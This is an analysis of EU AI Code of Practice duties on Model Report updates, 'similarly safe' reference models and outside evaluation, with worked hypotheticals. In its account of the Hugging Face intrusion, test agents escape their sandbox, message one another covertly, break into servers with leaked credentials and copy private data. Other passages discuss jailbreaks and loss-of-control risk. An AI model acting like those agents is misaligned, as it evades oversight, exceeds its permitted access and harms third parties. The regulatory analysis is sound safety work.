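Every update must contain a changelog that describes how and why the company has updated the report, with a version number and a date. The AI Office can compare these entries with the company's product announcements. If a company launched a browser tool in May and its changelog has no entry until September, the AI Office can ask why the company thought the launch did not require an update to the report.

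### The six-monthly update

The regular update gives a company a second chance to catch any event it overlooked or too readily dismissed as unimportant. It also covers gradual change. Ten small rounds of fine-tuning may each seem harmless, but after six months the company has to assess their combined effect.

The duty covers models that are "amongst" the signatory's most capable on the market. An update sent for another reason presumably restarts the six-month period, because it must contain the same information and also follows a full assessment. A signatory that updates its reports often may therefore never owe a separate regular update.

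Any one of three exceptions is enough to release the company from the regular update.

The first exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update. The Code does not limit this to material changes, so even modest fine-tuning could rule out the exception. This makes the exception hard to use for a chatbot that its developer adjusts every few weeks. It is easier to use for a downloadable model, because the developer cannot change the copies people already have. But users can connect those copies to new tools and find better ways to prompt them, so a developer could claim that its model has not changed even though users are doing much more with it than they did six months earlier. If this undermines the safety case, the developer must still update the report, but only once it has noticed the problem.

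A company can also skip the update if it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month. This saves it from reassessing a model just before it publishes a report on a better one. But if the successor is delayed beyond the month, the company has not met the condition as written, and the update was arguably due all along. The company would answer that it honestly expected to release the successor on time. If the AI Office repeatedly accepted that answer, a company that kept expecting a release within weeks could put off the update indefinitely.

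The last exception covers a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The model has to qualify on every systemic risk the company has identified, so one that qualifies on bioweapons but not on cyber offence still needs the update. The drawback is that the company loses a regular occasion to check whether the comparison still holds.

The six-monthly duty can also stop applying to an older model, without the company needing an exception, once the model is no longer among the company's most capable. This can happen even if its risk has not fallen. Many customers may keep using it because it is cheaper or because they have built products around it, and the Code lists the number of users as a possible source of systemic risk. A specialised model that is weaker than the flagship overall but better at hacking raises a similar problem. The Code does not specify how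 many models count as most capable or whether a company should rank them separately for each risk. The company must still monitor the model and update the report when certain events occur until it retires the model, but it does not have to reassess the model by a fixed date.

### Twelve months in the life of one model

Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model on 1 March 2027, adds tools in May, learns of a jailbreak in June and plans a successor for the following February. Ignoring public holidays, its year might look like this:

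| Date | What happens | Next regular update due |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027 | The company releases the model and delivers the Model Report | 1 September 2027 |
| Monday 5 April | It starts 20 business days of tests on the model with a web browser and the ability to run code | 1 September 2027 |
| Friday 7 May | It has completed the full assessment and confirms the update | 1 September 2027 |
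| Monday 10 May | It switches on the tools | 1 September 2027 |
| Friday 14 May | It delivers the update | 14 November 2027 |
| Monday 14 June | An outside tester reports a jailbreak that defeats the bioweapons filter, which is one of the conditions listed in the report | 14 November 2027 |
| Thursday 17 June | The company blocks the jailbreak and continues its reassessment | 14 November 2027 |
| Friday 16 July | It confirms a second update | 14 November 2027 |
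| Wednesday 21 July | It delivers the second update | 21 January 2028 |
| Friday 21 January 2028 | It sends no regular update, because it plans to release a more capable model on 14 February | Exception claimed |
| Monday 7 February | Tests show that the successor needs stronger filters, so the company moves its release to 20 March | Exception in doubt |
| Tuesday 29 February | The latest update on the old model is more than seven months old | In dispute |

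The company assesses the tools before release because it chose to add them. But it blocks the jailbreak after three days and finishes the assessment a month later, because waiting for the assessment would have left the model less safe.

On 7 February the postponed successor is six weeks from release, so the company can no longer rely on the exception. A new round of evaluations lasting 20 business days would end on 3 March. But from 21 February the new release date is less than a month away, so the company could claim the exception a second time. If the AI Office accepted this, it would go eight months without an update on the old model, from 21 July to the successor's release on 20 March. The better reading is that the update fell due on 21 January once the original plan failed. A company can avoid the dispute by starting a regular assessment on time and abandoning it only once the successor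 has been released.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion shows how hard the rule on incidents can be to apply. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The test machines were supposed to have no internet access, but the agents got online through an internal server that supplied software packages, then searched outside services for answers to the test. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained some private data.

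An unreleased research model was the main culprit. But OpenAI also found that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, had reproduced an exploit and copied private test data into a public dataset. The main dates are these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage of the package server, but the managers responsible do not grasp how the agents have been communicating |
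| 9 July | OpenAI issues its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 |
| 10–12 July | Agents use leaked Hugging Face credentials and gain wide access to its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

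Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible for the breach. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events by the time OpenAI came forward, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

**What OpenAI reported to the EU**

An incident report and a Model Report update are separate documents. An incident report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for incident reports. The Model Report update has to explain whether the model is still safe enough to offer.

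The Code requires a company to submit an initial incident report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. On 20 July, OpenAI learned that its model was involved in such a breach, so its report was due by 25 July. The reporting duty already applied, although the Commission could not yet issue fines.

There is some doubt about which cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list cybersecurity breaches separately, and it prevails over the Code's wording. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

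According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office but did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Hennis had earlier thought that the report the Commission confirmed on 7 September was about that website, but Euractiv's later account contradicts this. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly, because it reported only the most serious of its known incidents.

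The date of OpenAI's report is unclear. OpenAI (2026) did not mention the AI Office in its announcement of 21 July or in the additions it made a week later. Euractiv gives no date, and Hennis notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report it confirmed or under which provision OpenAI had filed it. These accounts are therefore not enough to determine whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

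**Whether the Model Report needed an update**

The unreleased research model probably had no Model Report to update, because OpenAI never intended to release it and deactivated it after the incident. Post-market monitoring did not cover it, so only the duties that apply during development are relevant to such a model.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the more important case, assuming it was on the EU market and its base model was too new to qualify for the later 2027 deadline. OpenAI had some good arguments against updating its report. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) already treated Sol as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, so its hacking skill was already known. The research model had also done most of the damage, and OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the public version's safeguards.

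The arguments for an update are stronger. Under the Code, a model includes versions with few or no safeguards when a company assesses systemic risk, so OpenAI could not dismiss the tested version of Sol as a different model. Filters that block customers' requests for cyberattacks may also do little to stop an agent that starts one while pursuing an innocent task. A "High" rating for cyber capability does not measure that risk, which concerns propensity and loss of control.

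The circumstances could also recur in ordinary use. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board during the incident came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Customers also give agents impossible tasks, and if agents respond by looking for unauthorised ways round the problem, the company needs to show that its public safeguards would stop them.

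OpenAI therefore probably had to update the report on Sol, or at least reassess its case on loss of control. The time limit would have started running by 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion. By 26 August it had enough information to publish a detailed investigation. If new evaluations took another 20 business days, they would have finished on 23 September, so an update by early October would have been reasonable.

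One OpenAI team had already seen the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. If that counts as the company "becoming aware" of a near miss, OpenAI should have considered it when assessing Sol for release in July. If senior managers must first understand what happened, poor internal communication would delay the duty. The Code does not settle which reading is correct, but the first gives companies a reason to pass warnings upwards.

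Other developers had to consider the incident too. OpenAI's reports gave them enough detail to compare the models involved with their own, and OpenAI expected many outside models to reach comparable capabilities soon. A company selling a similar agent needed to check whether its agent would also break out of a restricted environment when it got stuck. The company did not necessarily have to send the AI Office an update if its existing tests gave a convincing answer.

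Neither Euractiv nor Hennis mentions an updated Model Report for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI may still have sent one. The AI Office treats these reports as confidential, and companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office's information requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office could check in each of these areas whether OpenAI's case for Sol still held after July.

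## How a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer"

A developer that has just assessed its largest model would learn little from repeating the full assessment on a smaller or nearly identical one. The Code therefore lets a signatory compare the new model with a safe reference model, which is one it already has grounds to consider safe. If the comparison succeeds for a particular risk, the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk, and the signatory can skip some duties, such as using outside evaluators.

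*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) explains the clause's purpose using three sizes of Anthropic's Claude: Opus, the largest, then Sonnet and Haiku. A company that trains all three at once, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two has very little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, described the clause as broad and saw it as one way the Code focuses on the frontier.

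Opus cannot serve as the reference until the AI Office has received the Opus Model Report. A company that releases all three models on Monday 1 March 2027 should therefore send in that report first. If it uses the 15-business-day delay instead, the AI Office may have only an interim report on Opus until 22 March. On a strict reading, an interim report is not enough, so Opus could not serve as the reference for Sonnet and Haiku on release day.

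The clause grew out of the idea of "safely derived models" in the March 2025 draft. Hugging Face welcomed that idea in *EU AI Act* because it avoided duplicate work. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) used the term "safe originator models". An early version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers, treated a derived model as a minor modification of one that the company had already assessed. The final Code compares the two models' risks and no longer requires one to be derived from the other, so a model with its own pre-training run can now qualify.

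### What makes a safe reference model

Under Appendix 2.1 of the Code, a model qualifies as a safe reference model if it was on the EU market before 10 July 2025, when the Commission published the Code, or if its developer has completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and delivered a Model Report to the AI Office. The older models are weaker references because they need no assessment under the Code.

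The cut-off for qualifying by age is slightly earlier than the cut-off in the Act. The developer of a model released on 20 July 2025 has until August 2027 to comply with the Act, but the model was released ten days too late to qualify by age. It cannot serve as a reference until its developer has assessed it and sent in a report. A model that was available only in the United States in June 2025 does not qualify by age either, because the cut-off applies to release on the EU market.

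The signatory must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's relevant characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The Code assumes this visibility for any model the signatory developed itself. This assumption may be too generous if the company kept poor records of an old model, but the company will still need test scores for that model.

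Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), updated in August 2025 to match the final Code, limits this condition to evidence from monitoring and incident reports. The Code has no such limit, so a credible warning from an employee or an outside researcher would count too.

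This condition could matter for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time of the Hugging Face intrusion. Even if the AI Office had a Model Report on Sol, OpenAI could hardly have used it as a safe reference model for loss of control after July 2026 without first reassessing that risk.

It is less clear whether OpenAI could still have used Sol as a reference for biology. A model becomes a reference "with regard to a systemic risk", in the singular, but the condition about other grounds for concern refers to the model's systemic risks in general. Read literally, that condition means serious doubts about loss of control would rule Sol out for every risk. That seems harsh, since the evidence on biology might be sound. But a developer should not sell a model with any unacceptable risk, so it would be odd to use one as a standard of safety.

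### Using another company's model

The reference model can come from a company other than the signatory. This could help a company that modifies another developer's model so heavily that the company becomes the provider of a new one, because the original model would be the natural comparison.

A signatory may struggle to learn enough about the original model when another company developed it. The Code assumes sufficient visibility only if the signatory has all the information it would need to fully assess that model, including the parameters. Downloading an open model provides the parameters, but not necessarily details of the training data or the developer's built-in safeguards. A company that uses a rival's model through an API does not even have the parameters. The Code does not rule out showing sufficient visibility in some other way, but the company would have to allow a wider safety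 margin for whatever it does not know.

The other company's model must also meet the condition on age or assessment. Suppose a Chinese developer that has not signed the Code released an open model in Europe in January 2025. That model is old enough to serve as the reference model. A model it released in January 2026 probably cannot, however safe it is, because a developer outside the Code has no duty to produce a Model Report.

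If the original developer is a signatory, the second company may still have to ask whether the AI Office has received the report, because these reports are confidential. The Code's recitals encourage developers to share safety information with companies that license or modify their models, and a licence agreement could require it. Direct competitors would rarely share enough information for a comparison, so comparisons across companies are most likely between business partners.

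### What the comparison requires

Once the signatory has a reference model, it applies the conditions in Appendix 2.2, which cover risk scenarios, test scores and other known differences between the two models. The new model must meet all of them.

The signatory must carry out the risk identification step for the new model before turning to benchmarks. It must then consider whether the new model could foreseeably cause harm in a materially different way from the reference model. In one of METR's sample scenarios for biology, a malicious person with basic knowledge gets step-by-step guidance on developing a pathogen. A smaller text model might give the same kind of help, but less well. A model that could use live video of the person's laboratory work to correct mistakes would create a different scenario, even if its knowledge of biology were weaker.

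The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The Code does not name the benchmarks but requires them to be at least state of the art. METR's examples include Cybench for hacking and the Virology Capabilities Test for biology. For harmful manipulation, METR lists only two studies of persuasion, so a signatory may struggle to find a suitable benchmark for that risk.

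A model that scores higher than the reference model on even one test normally does not qualify. But the signatory may disregard a minor gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk. For example, it could probably ignore a two-point gain on textbook questions about viruses, because the answers are easy to look up. The same gain on a test of troubleshooting failed experiments would be harder to dismiss, because an attacker is much more likely to lack that skill.

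The rule on scores makes sense only for tests where a higher score means more danger. If a test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, a lower score is worse. The rule is best read as requiring the new model to do no worse than the reference model on safety.

The Code calls these benchmarks "light-weight", which suggests automated sets of questions or tasks rather than long trials with human participants. But the signatory must run them under Measure 3.2, which brings in the Code's full standards for model evaluations:

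- The testers need suitable expertise and enough time, computing power and access to the model.
- The results must be reproducible and must say something about how the model behaves outside the test.
- The testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, with effort that at least matches what the relevant malicious users could manage.
- The test setup must match the model's expected use, including its tools.

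A benchmark can therefore be small, but the company still has to run it carefully. Companies also run quick tests during development that do not have to meet these standards. They can use those results for the comparison only if the tests met the standards anyway.

The company should test both models in the same way. If it tested the reference model in 2025 with simple prompts and the new model in 2027 with much better agent software, the difference in scores would partly reflect the software. The company may need to retest the reference model, especially if that model is old enough to have qualified as a reference without an assessment.

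There must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. The Code's examples are differences in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the new model is materially riskier.

This condition covers problems that the benchmarks miss. Suppose a company leaves the bioweapons filter off its small model to reduce running costs. The small model may know less than the large one but still give an attacker more help, because the large model's filter would block the request. Campos's example therefore works only if Sonnet and Haiku have similar safeguards.

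The word "known" seems to give only limited protection to a company that overlooks a difference between the models. A company that built both models can hardly claim it did not know about a missing filter. It also has to look for new kinds of risk during the identification step, which limits its ability to stay ignorant.

The signatory must allow a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for uncertainty about the scores, the other differences between the models and its knowledge of the reference model. For scores, this seems to conflict with the rule that a negligible margin of error does not matter. That rule lets the new model score slightly higher than the reference model, while the safety margin may require it to score lower.

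The two rules fit together if the safety margin depends on how precise the test is. Suppose the reference model succeeds at 34% of a set of hacking tasks. If repeated runs vary by only a fraction of a point, a new model that succeeds at 34.2% has effectively the same score. If they vary by three points, the company should not treat 36% as a tie. It might require the new model to score 31% or less before concluding that it is no more capable. The Code gives no figures, so the company has to justify its own margin.

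The company decides for itself whether the model qualifies. It must explain in the new model's Model Report how both models meet the criteria, and the AI Office can challenge that explanation.

### One risk and one version at a time

When a model qualifies for one systemic risk but not another, the company still has to assess the other in full, as METR's template makes clear. The company therefore needs a separate comparison for each of the four risks that every signatory must consider, and for any others it has identified. The appendices don't require it to use the same reference model for every risk.

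The comparison is also between just one version of each model. This is an exception to the Code's usual risk assessment, which considers a model's most advanced, least protected and most widely used versions together.

A company might release a new model as a public chat version, a coding agent and a version for approved biologists that answers more questions about pathogens. Even if the chat version is similarly safe to an earlier chatbot, the other two do not qualify automatically, because the coding agent has different tools and the biologists' version has weaker filters. The company must compare each of those two separately or assess them in the ordinary way.

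The company should also specify which version of the reference model it is using. An earlier model may have had strict filters in its public version but not in its version for vetted users. The new model might look safe compared with the version for vetted users but not compared with the public one.

### A small model with a new tool

Suppose a signatory released a large model in January 2027 after a full assessment and has given the AI Office the Model Report. In April the signatory wants to release a small model from a separate pre-training run. The small model has the same filters as the large one, but it also has a tool the large model has never had, which lets it operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the pointer and typing.

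The large model meets the conditions for a safe reference. The company built it, so the Code assumes that the company knows enough about it, and nothing has happened since January to cast doubt on its safety. The company then runs four benchmarks, on which repeated runs vary by up to three points:

| Test | Large model | Small model without the tool | Small model with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
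| Virology questions | 62% | 48% | 49% |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| Finding flaws in software | 58% | 45% | 47% |
| Simulated break-ins | 34% | 26% | 39% |

**Biology.** In the main scenario for the large model, it gives a novice written instructions. The new tool could change this if it let the small model run specialist design software or order materials for the user. The company tests for both and finds that the small model uses the software too poorly to add anything, and that its filters block suspicious orders.

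On this evidence, there is no materially different scenario. Even with the tool, the small model scores 13 points lower than the large model on biology, far more than the variation between runs. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The small model therefore qualifies as similarly safe for biology.

The large model can help a hacker write code for a cyberattack, but the hacker has to do much of the work. The small model could use its new tool to log in to stolen accounts, move between programs and carry out the attack itself. Someone could also run many copies at once. This scenario is materially different, which is enough to stop the small model from qualifying as "similarly safe or safer".

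The scores lead to the same result, but only if the company tests the small model with the tool, which it has to do because it plans to sell the model that way. The small model succeeds in 26% of the simulated break-ins without the tool and 39% with it, compared with 34% for the large model. Its lower score on finding software flaws does not make up for this, because to qualify it cannot score higher than the large model on any relevant test.

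The tool is also a known difference that could increase the risk. The Code lists computer use and access to tools among the possible sources of systemic risk. A company that tested the small model without the tool and relied on the lower score would be ignoring its plan to include the tool in the product.

The tool probably prevents the small model from qualifying as similarly safe for loss of control, because an agent that operates a computer has more ways to act without permission. It may also do so for harmful manipulation if the model could run large numbers of social media accounts. In that case the company would get reduced duties for biology but would have to assess the other three fixed risks in full.

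The company could instead release the small model without the tool. That version has lower scores, the same filters and no new way to act, so it might well qualify for all four risks. But the result would not carry over to a later version with the tool.

The November 2025 revision of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* commits a developer to running lighter tests before it gives a model new tools, even during development. The company could learn early from such a test that the break-in score was rising, but it would still need to run the more careful benchmarks that the comparison requires.

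### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

The comparison is harder when two products have the same abilities but different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The discussion below uses these products to illustrate the rules and does not describe what Anthropic filed with the AI Office.

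Fable and Mythos are probably two versions of one model under EU law, so one Model Report could cover both. The Code's rule on single versions still seems to allow comparing them, but the reference version needs a full assessment first.

Mythos and Fable should score about the same on hacking and biology tests if Anthropic tests them properly. Fable might appear weaker because it refuses more questions, but testers are supposed to look for refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is. The scores would therefore reflect little of the difference between the two products.

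The main obstacle is that Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which could foreseeably increase the risk. Anthropic could reply that it limits Mythos to vetted users, which the Code recognises as a safeguard. But a dishonest employee at an approved organisation, or a criminal with a stolen login, would still face fewer filters than on Fable. A benchmark cannot show that vetting makes up for this, so Mythos probably would not qualify for cyber offence or biology.

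**Fable compared with Mythos.** Fable is the same model as Mythos with stronger safeguards, so this comparison looks easier. But the case for Mythos may depend on only approved organisations having access, while anyone can use Fable. A person who got past Fable's filters could reach much the same abilities without any vetting, which is a materially different scenario from misuse by an approved customer.

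Fable would have a stronger claim to be "similarly safe or safer" if the safety case for Mythos did not depend on vetting, for example because the underlying model was not capable enough to need it. Otherwise Anthropic would need direct evidence that Fable's filters can withstand determined attackers, and producing that evidence would involve much of the work that the comparison is supposed to save.

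The results could differ for the other fixed risks. Anthropic says Fable's additional safeguards concern cybersecurity and biology, so they may do little to reduce harmful manipulation. Mythos could plausibly qualify as similarly safe to Fable for that risk, since it has the same abilities and presumably far fewer users. The case for Fable being similarly safe to Mythos is weaker because a widely available model can influence more people.

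Loss of control is harder to judge. Filters against hacking may also stop an agent that starts hacking on its own initiative. If they do, Mythos could be riskier even though its customers are trustworthy. Before using either version as a reference for the other, Anthropic would need to test whether the filters stop such an agent.

The comparison would probably save Anthropic little work on Fable, because a full assessment of Fable already has to cover versions of the underlying model with few or no safeguards. The clause is more useful for a separately trained small model, such as the Haiku in Campos's example, which would otherwise need a full assessment of its own.

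## Which duties are reduced and which remain

A similarly safe model still needs its own Model Report before release. The report must also justify the model's status by explaining how the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions (Measure 7.3, point 1(h)). If the company used no outside evaluators, it has to say why (Measure 7.4). The report may therefore be slightly longer than an ordinary one. The Code reduces four other duties, all of which let people outside the company test the model or read about it.

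### What falls away and what stays

| Area | What the company may skip | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release (Appendix 3.5) | Evaluations by independent external evaluators | Run its own evaluations |
| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | Free access for outside evaluators | Monitor the model itself until retirement |
| Report updates (Measure 7.6) | The update every six months | Update the report when something undermines the safety case, and before releasing a deliberate change that does so |
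| Publication (Measure 10.2) | A public summary of the Model Report | Give the AI Office the full report |
| Safeguards and security (Commitments 5 and 6) | Nothing | Keep the risks acceptable and protect the model against theft |
| Serious incidents (Commitment 9) | Nothing | Report them on the usual deadlines |

No measure exempts the company from its own testing. Samwald and colleagues mention "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that they expected it to shrink, but the Code expressly removes only the parts that involve outsiders.

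The internal work should still be lighter, because the Code lets a company match the depth of its assessment to the risk. The company has already run benchmarks for the comparison, and it can reuse much of its analysis of the reference model. But it must still run open-ended tests for behaviour nobody predicted, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. Campos therefore seems optimistic in thinking that a company would have very little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

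The deadlines for incident reports don't change either. After learning that its model was involved in an incident, the company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. It must then send a further report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

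The comparison can even create work after release. An incident involving a "similar model" can require an update, and the Code's definition of that term includes safe reference models. If criminals use the large model to break into a bank, the company has to check whether its report on the small model still holds. It would struggle to argue that the two models have little in common, because it has already relied on their similarity.

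Under the same definition, if the company knows that customers have connected the large model to laboratory software, it must test the small model with similar software too, unless it can rule out that use.

The Code's promise not to retaliate against evaluators appears in the same measure as the duty to give them free access. When a company doesn't give that access for a similarly safe model, a researcher who tests the model through an ordinary paid account may not be able to rely on the promise. The company could then lose a source of warnings about a model it also released without outside testing.

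### Which risks each relief covers

The exemptions from outside testing apply to each systemic risk separately. Measure 3.5 lifts the duty to give free access only for "the same systemic risk". Appendix 3.5 is less explicit about testing before release, but it imposes the duty for each risk separately, so the exemption presumably applies separately too.

In the earlier example, the small model with the computer-use tool qualified as similarly safe for biology but not for cyber offence. Its developer therefore needs outside evaluators for cyber offence but not for biology. It also needs them for loss of control and harmful manipulation if the tool prevents the model from qualifying for those risks.

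The relief from six-monthly updates, by contrast, applies only if the model qualifies as similarly safe for every identified risk. Without the tool, the small model might qualify for all four fixed risks. But if the company had also identified a risk to privacy and the model did not qualify for that one, the relief would not apply.

Relief from the six-monthly duty may not matter much for a small model, because the duty covers only a company's most capable models. It is more useful for a model about as capable as the company's flagship, such as a new one that matches the flagship's scores at half the running cost.

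Measure 10.2 exempts a company from publishing a summary of the Model Report if the model "is a similarly safe or safer model", but does not specify for which risks. A company could argue that qualifying for one risk is enough, since the rule on updates includes the words "for each identified systemic risk" and Measure 10.2 does not. But then the developer of the small model with the tool could use its biology result to avoid publishing anything about hacking, the risk on which the model failed the comparison. Under its own terms, the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours requiring the model to qualify for every risk. A reasonable compromise would let the company leave only the part on biology out of the summary.

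A company may also skip the public summary of its Framework, but only if all its models are similarly safe. A company that uses its own flagship as the reference will rarely meet this condition, because the flagship would itself have to be similarly safe to another model. The exemption mainly helps companies whose models are no more dangerous than older models or other developers' models.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) called the public summaries a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework and many model cards left out safety evaluations. But the Code requires a summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so some companies may publish nothing even without the relief for similarly safe models.

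### When the reference model loses its status

A reference model can lose its status after a company has relied on it, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another safe reference model or to complete everything it skipped.

Suppose that on 14 June 2027 outside researchers show that the large model helps novices with pathogens far more than the company's tests had found. The large model can no longer serve as a reference for biology, and the company has until 14 December to choose another reference model or do the missing work on the small model.

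The company may struggle to find a replacement among its older models, because the small model probably outscores most of them on at least one relevant test. If it finds none, it has to bring in outside evaluators for biology and offer free access to others. It may also have to publish a summary and return to six-monthly updates. If it advertises for evaluators for 20 business days and gives them another 20 to run the tests, it must open the call by Monday 18 October to finish by Friday 10 December. That leaves one working day before the deadline to deal with the results, so it should start much earlier.

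The company has six months to carry out the duties it skipped, but if the researchers' findings undermine the case for the small model, it must also update that model's report within a reasonable time, which probably means weeks. These deadlines could conflict, because an update requires a full assessment, which normally includes outside evaluators once the exemption has ended. The six-month rule is more specific, so the company can probably update the report with its own tests first and add the outside results later.

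The Code does not specify exactly when the six months begin. Since a reference model must be free of "reasonable grounds" to believe its risks are unacceptable, the status should end when those grounds exist. The six months should start then, so a company that doesn't accept the researchers' findings until September should not have until March to act on them.

There is no such period when the new model itself stops qualifying. If the company adds the computer-use tool to a version that qualified without it, the large model is still a valid reference, but the new version no longer qualifies as similarly safe to it. Because the company chose to make this change, if the tool undermines the safety case, the company must finish the full assessment, including any outside evaluations, before releasing the tool.

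### Other routes to a lighter report

Companies can also shorten their reports in ways that have nothing to do with similarly safe models.

**Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps** may give less detail in a Model Report, but they must still cover every topic. They also still need outside evaluation, though they can ask the AI Office for help with it.

A **joint report** can cover several models when the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. A similarly safe model should usually meet this condition, since its justification depends on the reference model. The company should finish assessing the reference model first and deliver the joint report before releasing the similarly safe model, so that the AI Office has the reference model's report in time.

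A company can refer to an earlier report instead of repeating information it has already given the AI Office, such as a description of its training methods. Doing so does not reduce the testing it must do.

Separately, a model is exempt from all of Commitment 6, which covers protection against theft and unauthorised access, if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

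This exemption is separate from similarly safe status and depends only on capability. A model with no filters could be exempt from the security duties because a more capable model is available for download, but still need outside evaluators because it is riskier than any safe reference model. A small model may be similarly safe to its developer's flagship and still need full protection against theft, because no downloadable model is as capable.

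The exemption may go too far. Commitment 6 also requires companies to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves to outside systems, and to check training data for tampering. These measures can be useful even for a model that is not worth stealing. The Code also does not explain how to make the comparison when a model is weaker overall than a downloadable one but better at hacking.

### The dispute over outside testing

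The exemption from outside evaluation before release probably saves the most time and work. Without it, a company that has to advertise for evaluators may need four weeks for the call and another four for the tests, plus staff to arrange access and answer questions.

In 2025, 46 technology chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models, according to AI Frontiers. Companies also have specific reasons to resist compulsory outside testing. Evaluators may need to see training data, the model's internal workings and a version without safeguards, all of which could help a competitor or a criminal. According to the Code, such access can create security risks. Qualified evaluators may also be hard to find.

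It is also unclear how much outsiders can establish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. She thinks that researchers have no agreed way to test whether more capable systems would try to weaken or escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. If she is right, a compulsory evaluation could give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

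The basic argument for outside testing is that companies should not be "grading their own homework", as AI Frontiers put it. A company under pressure to release a model has a motive to accept a reassuring result, and its staff may all overlook the same problems.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason to use outside evaluators. The company cannot publish all its safety information, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The Code similarly requires them to be financially independent.

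**What METR found**

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are good evidence of what outside reviewers can add. The risk reports serve much the same purpose as a Model Report, since they explain why the company considers the risk from its models low.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR's reviewers thought the claim was probably right as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version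 also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This kind of criticism would be useful under the Code even though the reviewers agreed that the risk was low, because it affects which conditions a company should list as undermining its case. If the risk is low because the model is too weak to do much harm, the case may fail as soon as the company makes the model more capable. A company that attributes the low risk to its safeguards instead could miss when it needs to reassess.

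Jurkovic and colleagues described the October review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review would not have satisfied Appendix 3.5, which requires outsiders to evaluate the model itself. The veto would also have been a problem, because the Code expects evaluators to keep control over publishing their findings. But if reviewers found these weaknesses just by reading a report, evaluators with proper access might find more.

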